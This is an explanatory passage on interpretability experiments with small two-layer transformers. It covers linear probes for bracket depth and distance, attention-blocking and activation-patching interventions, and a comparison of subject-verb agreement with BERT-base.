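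Linear probes could predict depth and distance from the vectors. The top of the stack was visible in the second layer's attention, which gave the correct opening bracket at least about 98% of the weight. On harder versions of the task, removing the directions for depth didn't lower accuracy, and removing two directions for distance had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

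The researchers also ran the models on corrupted inputs and restored the original vectors at a single stage of the computation each time. Restoring them just before the second layer's attention step corrected almost none of the answers, while restoring them just after it corrected all of them. That attention step therefore retrieves the bracket needed for the answer.

Further tests by Sharma and colleagues showed that depth and distance both help determine where the second layer directs its attention, so the models make some use of them. The comparison between the interventions is also uneven, because removing a direction takes away one kind of information, while blocking an attention link takes away everything the later position could get from that bracket, including its type.

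A model of the same size that learned subject-verb agreement from simple template sentences behaved similarly. Blocking the one link from verb to subject reduced its accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. Such a model has only two layers with one attention head each, so information about the subject has few other routes to the verb. In BERT-base, blocking the direct link between the masked verb and its subject had lowered accuracy by only about 10%.
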